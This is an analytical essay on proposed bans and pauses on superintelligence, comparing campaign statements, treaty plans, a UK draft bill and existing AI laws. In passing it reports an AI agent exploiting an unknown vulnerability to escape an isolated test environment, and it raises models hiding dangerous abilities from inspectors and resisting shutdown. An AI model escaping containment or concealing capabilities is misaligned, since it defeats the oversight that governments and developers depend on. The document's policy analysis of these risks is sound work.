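The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It published its statement on 22 October 2025, and the first signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. More than 50,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through another group, Ekō.

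In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both:

1. "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control; and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The statement does not name anyone to decide whether either condition has been met, and the choice of judge could settle the outcome. In a 2023 survey, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences assessed the effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while the other 62% thought the chance was lower. An official who defined consensus as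 a majority of researchers putting the risk below 10% could have declared the first condition met two years before the statement existed. An official who required near-unanimity, or a risk below one in a million, might never declare it met.

"Public buy-in" is equally undefined. It could mean an opinion poll, a referendum, an election or a vote in a legislature, and the statement does not specify which country's public has to agree. The institute has used polling itself. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of those 95% may have had no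 opinion. If polls were the test of buy-in, the choice of question could determine whether a ban continued.

The words "not lifted before" mean that meeting both conditions would allow the ban to end but not require it, so a legislature that had enacted the ban could still refuse to repeal it. The statement is therefore compatible with leaving the final decision to elected members, though that is not one of its demands.

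Signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, who had supported licensing in Senate testimony in 2023, described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A regulator could apply such a requirement to one model at a time, whereas a prohibition that lasts until scientific opinion changes worldwide would cover every developer, including one with good evidence that its system was safe.

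### What PauseAI means by democratic control

PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement, wants to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and "keep them under democratic control". Its fullest plan proposes a treaty that every UN member would sign (PauseAI, 2024).

An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve new training runs above a certain size (the proposal suggests one billion parameters) and deployments after testing. Stricter rules would apply to models more powerful than GPT-4, defined as those with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Developers could train such a model only if its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, in which case the pause would be permanent.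 A revised version, PauseAI (2025), replaced the reference to GPT-4 in its opening demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", which will not date as quickly but is less specific and so harder to write into a bill.

The agency would presumably judge safety, since it would grant the approvals, but nobody has the job of certifying democratic control. The proposal says a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control, but it does not mention a vote in any legislature. Elmore's essay *Pause World*, which supports the campaign, suggests that a body like the United Nations would provide democratic oversight through its democratic members. She considers even a treaty between the United States and China an improvement, because two governments represent more people than a few companies do. That is a much weaker idea of democratic control than having elected legislators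 vote on whether to allow a particular system.

A treaty would normally give legislatures some say at the start. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and in Britain the House of Commons can block ratification. After that, the agency would decide which models to allow, and a legislature that disliked its decisions might have no remedy except to press its government to leave the treaty.

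### Proposals that name a judge

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have tried to turn the Statement on Superintelligence into a working treaty. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 36 times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, including from American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary*. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

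Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Governments may need that speed if new methods make dangerous models cheaper to train. The small size also means that two executives could change a threshold for every AI developer in the world without asking a parliament.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that AI development continue until government AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable, and then pause. If the institutes were understaffed or disagreed, development would continue, whereas under the Statement on Superintelligence the ban would stay in place.

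WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. It does not specify who would appoint the evaluators. A later demand describes a pause "until a global treaty is drafted". Under that wording, the pause could end before any country had ratified the treaty or any company had proved its systems safe.

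| Proposal | When development could go ahead | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in, if the ban is then lifted | Nobody named |
| PauseAI | Once safety is guaranteed and control is democratic | An international agency on safety, nobody named on control |
| Scher and colleagues | When the dangers have been dealt with, possibly after decades | A council led by the United States and China |
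| Existential Risk Observatory | Until the risks become unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
| WeMove Europe | Once companies prove their systems safe | Independent evaluators |

### Des Browne's comparison with nuclear weapons

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed both ControlAI's statement and the Statement on Superintelligence. He explained why in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary he wrote for the defence think tank RUSI as he retired from the House of Lords.

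Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that today's AI scientists, by contrast, are reporting that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, whereas a superintelligent system could do all three.

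The comparison supports caution, though it slightly overstates how much the scientists agree. The physicists of 1945 could calculate the danger from theory, but AI researchers have no comparable theory, and their estimates of the risk differ widely. On balance, that uncertainty strengthens Browne's case, because few people would have accepted the nuclear test if a large minority of physicists had put the chance of destroying the planet at 10%.

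Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. He points out that the AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree, so it could not stop a dangerous project. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but Berger says the country is "completely reliant" on American and Chinese models. The ban's main value would be diplomatic, since Britain could more credibly ask other governments to accept a restriction it had already adopted.

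Other signatories argue that the world doesn't need superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and the Future of Life Institute wants controllable tools for particular problems in health and energy. Yoshua Bengio, who is less opposed to the goal, wants scientists to first work out how to build systems that cannot harm people, and wants the public to have a much stronger say. According to Ahmed, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. Under that system, officials would decide on individual products.

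### Money, framing and feasibility

Opponents can portray these campaigns as the project of a few wealthy donors. Particle News names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. Legislators should know who pays for a briefing, especially when the same group later offers them a draft bill. But Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he would probably lose money from a ban.

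The campaign's defenders reply that the industry has far better access. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They concede that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who do not have to disclose such meetings.

Another complaint about short statements is that they hide disagreements. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to its statement lists concerns ranging from unemployment and lost freedoms to extinction. Someone who signed because of jobs may not accept a safety test that covers only loss of control. The institute answers that the statement was meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, which it can do without settling the details of a law. That answer is reasonable for a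 petition, but a legislator who has signed one still has to decide who would lift the ban.

Feasibility is the most serious difficulty. Many people do not see PauseAI's global treaty as politically palatable, according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. PauseAI urges individual countries to pause "right now" but says they can't be expected to hold back for long if others do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, they estimate that a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

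Browne replies that no state gains from a technology nobody can control, so all of them should be able to agree. That argument works only for governments that expect to lose control of the technology, and even they may suspect a rival of cheating. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on inspection. They would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

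PauseAI expects training costs to fall until someone could build a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, with enforcement like that used against illegal pornography, and limiting improvements in computer hardware. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. Both proposals would affect many more people than the few companies that now build frontier AI, and in the United States a ban on publishing algorithms would face a strong First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and would create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

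## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it as part of its British campaign. The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate such a system, and no minister or regulator could license an exception. Most of the text concerns work that might lead to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would write many of the rules for that work, usually without a vote in Parliament.

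### The draft and the bill in Parliament

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a Ten Minute Rule motion on "Artificial superintelligence" in the Commons on 8 September. This procedure lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. If the House agrees, the MP can present the bill with only a title and a summary of its purpose, and publish the full text later.

ControlAI already had a full text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft has 42 clauses and dates from May 2026 at the latest. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the group's publication of the proposed law on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech.

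Press accounts differ on the bill's name. Stan calls the bill in Parliament the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security", while Out-Law News uses the draft's longer title. The purpose and definition they quote match the draft almost word for word. An MP can revise a text before the House prints it, so the printed bill's clauses are worth checking against the draft's.

### A system that could defeat the state

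The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities. Those authorities are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and police forces.

Unlike the main test in the Sanders–Casar bill, the British draft's test does not compare a system's performance with that of humans. Under the draft, a system that was very good at hacking and poor at everything else could count as superintelligence.

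In his speech, Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The definition is broader because it depends on a system's capabilities, so even a perfectly obedient system could qualify if it gave its owner the means to defeat the army.

The word "and" in the list of authorities leaves some doubt about whether a system must be able to overcome all four. A court would probably decide that one is enough, since a plural in a British statute normally includes the singular. On that reading, a model that could evade the intelligence services while disabling the electricity grid would meet the test.

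Current models may be closer to this than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, describes an agent that used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. The organisations affected by that summer's incidents had all met their countries' cyber security standards. None of the incidents came close to seriously damaging national security, but a prosecutor would have to prove only that a system could cause such damage. In a Crown Court trial, the jury would decide whether it could, perhaps on evidence that the intelligence services would prefer to keep secret.

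### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor. One is a precursor resource, a measurable input that is essential to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list computing power as a precursor resource. Data-centre operators and other suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must record who their customers are, how much computing power each gets and, where known, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, must report a suspicion that someone is using its resources to commit an offence under the Act.

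Under the bill, nobody needs permission to buy or use computing power. ControlAI's earlier policy brief proposed licences for large training runs and for data centres, but the bill replaces both with monitoring. A company could train a model with 10²⁷ operations without permission if it followed the other rules.

A precursor skill is an ability that indicates a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four:

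- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing, making or obtaining high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. Even so, the third skill covers some ordinary business activity, and an agent that could run an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers would probably have it.

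The bill would require the Home Secretary to make regulations that oblige developers to take precautions against "material improvements" in precursor skills. Developers would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding the relevant behaviour, and manage other abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill. Merely owning a model with a precursor skill would not be an offence.

The last requirement could affect nearly every general-purpose model, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking. Narayan reported that leading models were improving quickly at cyber tasks in tests by the government's AI Security Institute. Every five months from late 2024 onwards, they had become able to finish tasks about twice as long as before. Depending on how strict the regulations are, they could make it almost impossible to train a competitive frontier model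 in Britain, or might change very little. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, but leaves the Home Secretary to judge what is proportionate.

### The ban on automated AI research

The third kind of precursor, an accelerant, is a scientific or technical objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research and development as an accelerant. Anyone who intentionally works on a listed accelerant commits an offence, whether or not the work comes close to producing superintelligence.

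Research counts as automated if AI systems carry it out to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

If an agent proposes several ways to train a new model and a researcher studies them and picks one before training starts, the work is lawful. If the agent chooses a method itself, trains the model and uses the result to choose the next experiment, the company has probably committed an offence. Developers have for years used software to search automatically for better model designs, so the ban could cover some established practices as well as the runaway self-improvement that its supporters fear.

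It could also miss some of what they fear. The draft's test for precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research lacks that phrase. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage without reading the agent's plan. Adding the phrase to the research clause would fix this. Khanna's planned ban on self-improvement could have the same weakness.

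### Intent and recklessness

The ban applies from the first deliberate work towards superintelligence. It also covers operating a finished system, even one that a company uses only internally.

The first of two ways to commit the development offence is to intentionally do work designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The draft counts any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitation. A British security firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks to find and repair weaknesses might therefore be guilty of the bill's most serious offence. The firm could argue that its clients had authorised the access, but unauthorised attacks require much the same skill. The draft also rules out any defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

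The second way is recklessness. A developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk that its work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and it ignored that risk or continued when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

If a London laboratory took every precaution when training a general-purpose model but found that the model had become much better at hacking, the law would presume that there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the laboratory failed to consider the risk properly, or that a reasonable developer would not have gone ahead. If the laboratory had skipped a relevant precaution, that alone would prove recklessness unless the laboratory produced evidence to the contrary.

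The laboratory might point out that it had kept the model on isolated computers. The court would not have to give it credit for this, because the draft distinguishes preventing superintelligence from managing the danger once it exists. That distinction fits a ban, but it gives developers less reason to spend money on containment, which failed in the incidents of 2026.

People who share responsibility for a company's offence are guilty of it too. To escape conviction, they must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were doing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had suspicions and kept working would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

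### Life imprisonment and the destruction of the model

Under the draft, an individual who develops, deploys or operates superintelligence could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the Sanders–Casar bill. Automated AI research also carries a maximum sentence of life. The same sentencing range therefore applies to researchers who let an agent choose its next experiment and to people who try to build a system that could defeat the army, though judges would presumably give the researchers far shorter sentences.

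A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about £2.7 million a day for the same company.

After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would have to order the company to forfeit the model and any data, code and hardware relevant to the offence. The court would then have to have them destroyed, except for items needed as evidence or for an investigation. The government could not keep a confiscated system for its own use. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence either.

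### If ministers do nothing

The bill gives no one the power to license superintelligence, exempt a developer or change the definition of what is banned. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to permit superintelligence. A government with a Commons majority could pass one more easily than an American President could get a repeal through Congress, but it would have to do so openly.

The bill would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. Unlike many British Acts, it would not need a minister to sign a commencement order, so the basic ban on superintelligence would take effect on that date even if the Home Secretary did nothing.

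The rules on precursors, by contrast, depend on regulations that the Home Secretary has no deadline to make. Automated AI research becomes an offence only once the regulations list it, and the four skills and the precautions must also be set out in regulations. Because the Home Secretary "must" make these regulations, a campaign group could ask a court to enforce the duty, but a reluctant minister could still delay for a long time. Writing automated research and the four skills directly into the Act, as the draft does with the definition of superintelligence, could prevent this.

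The draft sets a deadline of six months after Royal Assent for a scheme that reduces the risk of prosecution for people who report accidents. For up to three months, therefore, an engineer who discovered that a model had become dangerous could face a life sentence while the scheme meant to encourage reporting was not yet in place.

In England and Wales, private citizens can bring a criminal case unless an Act requires official consent, which the draft bill does not. A campaign group could therefore start a case against a developer that the government did not want to prosecute, though the Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and end it.

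### Which decisions need a vote

Clause 39 makes the negative procedure the default for regulations, so they stand unless either House votes to annul them. The draft requires an affirmative vote in only three places.

| Decision by the Home Secretary | Parliament's part |
|---|---|
| List the four skills, computing power and automated AI research | Can annul |
| Add another resource to monitor | Can annul |
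| Add another skill | Must approve |
| Add another accelerant | Apparently must approve, but the clause contains an error |
| Set the precautions for developers | Receives an assessment, and can annul |
| Set the maximum fine for ignoring precautions | Can annul |
| Give enforcement powers to another public body | Can annul |
| Put a supplier on the monitoring register | None |
| Take a supplier off the register | Must approve |

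Oddly, under the bill MPs would have to approve the removal of a single data-centre company from a register, but would not have to approve the precautions that could determine whether anyone trains a frontier model in Britain.

Before setting those precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". It must explain how a developer's work could improve a dangerous skill, how each precaution reduces the risk, and why the precautions together are adequate but no stricter than necessary. The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. The assessment would give MPs something specific to criticise, but an MP who thought the precautions too weak could only try to annul them, which would leave developers with no precautions to follow.

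The numbering error in clause 6 affects one of the three votes. Clause 6(4) lets the Home Secretary add accelerants by regulation, but clause 6(5) requires an affirmative vote on regulations made "under subsection (5)", so it refers to itself. The drafters probably meant the sentence about automated research, now labelled 6(1)(c), to be a separate subsection, which would raise each later subsection number by one and correct the references. Read literally, the clause subjects regulations adding accelerants only to the negative procedure, although working on an accelerant can lead to life imprisonment.

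Clause 20(1) has a similar fault. It sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that provision requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment. The offence of ignoring precautions is in 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty. British courts can correct an obvious slip when Parliament's intention is clear, but they are more cautious with criminal laws. If the printed bill repeats either mistake, an MP could correct it with a short amendment.

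### Powers to stop work at once

The Home Secretary could also halt work without a vote by issuing a suspension notice. To do so, they must reasonably believe that someone has broken the Act or is likely to, and that continuing the work would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum.

The Home Secretary can issue an emergency direction to a developer that has done nothing wrong, if he or she reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary to reduce the risk. It lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it any number of times after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Disobeying either kind of order can lead to two years in prison.

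These powers resemble the stop orders in the FRONTIER Act but can apply earlier, when an AI system is only approaching a dangerous ability. The draft gives companies no special right of appeal, so they would have to seek judicial review. In such cases, judges usually examine whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was wise.

Inspectors could test a company's AI system without letting staff watch or record the tests. This is a sensible precaution because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to hide a dangerous ability.

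### A ban inside one country

The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but the draft defines such activities broadly. The ban would probably cover a training run in an American data centre if researchers in London designed and supervised it, because a substantial part of the technical work would take place in Britain. It would not cover a run that an American company planned and carried out entirely in California, even if the resulting system threatened Britain.

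The draft tries to address this through diplomacy. It requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, to hold or co-host at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and to report annually to Parliament. The government must also write plans for what to do if someone builds superintelligence anywhere in the world, and rehearse them every six months. The full plans would go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and the public would see a summary.

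These duties give legislators more information than influence. If the talks failed year after year, MPs would receive an explanation, but the British ban would continue until they repealed it.

### The September letter and the government's refusal

Sobel had been calling for a ban since at least December 2025, when he proposed in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence be made illegal. Three days after he introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of it. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, former civil service head Robin Butler and former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster.

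The letter asks Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Its signatories do not necessarily support every clause of the draft, such as the life sentence for automated research.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It had already declined to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Narayan said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

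Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September gives a better idea of what the government prefers. Narayan mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also promised to consider whether existing cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code need stronger protections for autonomous AI, and argued that existing good practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents.

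That is a fair argument against treating those incidents as proof that nobody can control current AI, but a weaker one for relying on guidance, because the organisations that failed to prevent them included OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. If they did not follow good practice voluntarily, legally requiring them to follow it seems a modest response. The government could support such a requirement and still reject Sobel's bill, because the requirement would not have to include a ban on superintelligence.

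Ministers have not settled on a law of their own. Asked in the Lords in July about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of statutory oversight (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

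### A shutdown power in a government bill

Sobel's earlier proposal, the March 2026 shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have been a smaller step because it would not have banned any research. According to ControlAI, Sobel told the *Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

The amendment uses the same definition of superintelligence as ControlAI's Canadian statement, so it covers only systems that can escape human oversight. This is narrower than the September draft, which could also cover a system that a criminal or a foreign state controls and uses as a weapon.

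The amendment had a practical advantage because it was attached to a government bill, which ministers would find time to pass. Ministers could also accept the shutdown power without agreeing to a permanent ban. However, when describing the cyber bill in September, Narayan mentioned only duties on essential services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. The amendment would also do nothing about a dangerous project before an emergency, whereas the draft's emergency direction could stop work while a skill was still developing.

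### Guardrails for growth

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a much broader programme in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne. The committee identified ten gaps in British law. Several concern the stages at which a government might intervene: too few controls on training and internal use, no requirement to provide evidence of safety before release, no adequate power to halt a deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases.

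The AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

The committee suggested that Britain may need to combine targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It did not include a domestic ban on superintelligence, but the two proposals are compatible because the committee was mainly concerned with risks from AI in general, and Sobel with preventing one kind of system from ever being built.

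The committee and Sobel's draft differ more on who should decide. The committee said that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Sobel's draft also leaves many decisions to ministers, but Parliament itself decides that the risk of superintelligence is unacceptable. The committee also wanted regulation to become more flexible as technology changes, which normally means giving ministers more power to change the rules.

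The committee's economic argument may appeal to a government that wants growth. The committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. This argument is stronger for rules on the products people use than for a ban on systems nobody has built, unless fear of those systems discourages people from using today's AI.

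### International principles first

Burnham has moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger than to supporting their bill. On 30 November he told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that he wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Business Quarter reported in December that he thought such international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

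There is a reasonable case for this order. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A strict national law might drive research abroad without making Britain safer, and ministers might later have to rewrite it to match an international agreement.

But G20 declarations are not binding, and in September all the group's members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments against creating new bodies for AI. An agreement that every member could accept might contain little about superintelligence. Sobel argues that AI safety must be part of the G20 presidency and that delaying talks increases the danger. His draft would make Britain adopt a ban while negotiating, so the domestic rules would not depend on the talks succeeding.

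Burnham's order would also change Parliament's role in the decision. If governments agree on principles first, MPs will probably receive a bill to carry them out, and ministers could resist major amendments by saying that other countries had already accepted the terms.

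## What has been enacted and what the other bills would need to pass

The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. China does require approval, but government agencies created that requirement, and it mainly concerns the content that chatbots produce for the public.

| Law | Permission before public release | Who can stop a model afterwards |
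|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not needed | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Not needed | No specific power |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not needed | No specific power |
| China's generative AI rules | Needed in practice | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model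 from theft. The provider judges its own test results and can release the model without the Commission's approval.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It usually starts by asking for documents. If they don't show whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to its source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Forkast reported that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

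This is a stop order, and the Commission can use it without a vote in the European Parliament. Parliament has more say over which models the law covers. If the Commission changes the compute threshold, either Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Under *Chadha*, a US law could not give one house of Congress this kind of veto.

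### How two states dropped a ban on unsafe releases

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would have judged the risk without needing an official's approval, and the state's Attorney General could have sued if that judgement was wrong.

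Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. The legislature did not override the veto, although Newsom's party held more than the two-thirds of seats needed in both houses. It has not overridden any governor in more than four decades.

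A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the ban. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that published a weak plan and followed it would probably comply with the law.

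New York also narrowed its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

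In both states, legislators voted for a ban on unsafe releases, and a governor of their own party would not accept it. Neither ban required prior approval, which would demand more of companies.

California may try again. In November 2026 it unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the federal bills may now leave states more room to regulate. The July version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have barred states from requiring outside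 approval for catastrophic risk before release. Hashim and colleagues describe the updated version as "a federal floor", which normally means that states can add stricter rules.

### China's filing rule works as a licence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. As written, this is close to a notification duty, because the older rules on algorithms let a company file within ten working days after launch.

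In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, makes companies file separately for a model before they open it to the public. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. The company cannot lawfully launch the service until the filing goes through, even if the regulator never responds. By the end of 2025, hundreds of services had passed.

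The standard is mainly about content. Under the national testing guidance, companies ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Its list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. A model could pass with a high score even if it can break into computer systems.

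The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not restrict training or internal use. Seven government agencies issued them, and China's legislature doesn't vote on the filings or on changes to the tests. The Chinese system shows that a country can require government approval for hundreds of models and still have a competitive AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that an approval requirement can catch the dangers that worry Sanders or Sobel, because the regulator mainly tests for other things.

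### Washington's voluntary review

The United States set up a form of pre-release review in 2026 without an Act of Congress. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump told security agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

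The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after classified tests. A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be weeks before the public release, though some press accounts described a review before public release. If a company planned to give partners access on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could begin examining the model on 1 September.

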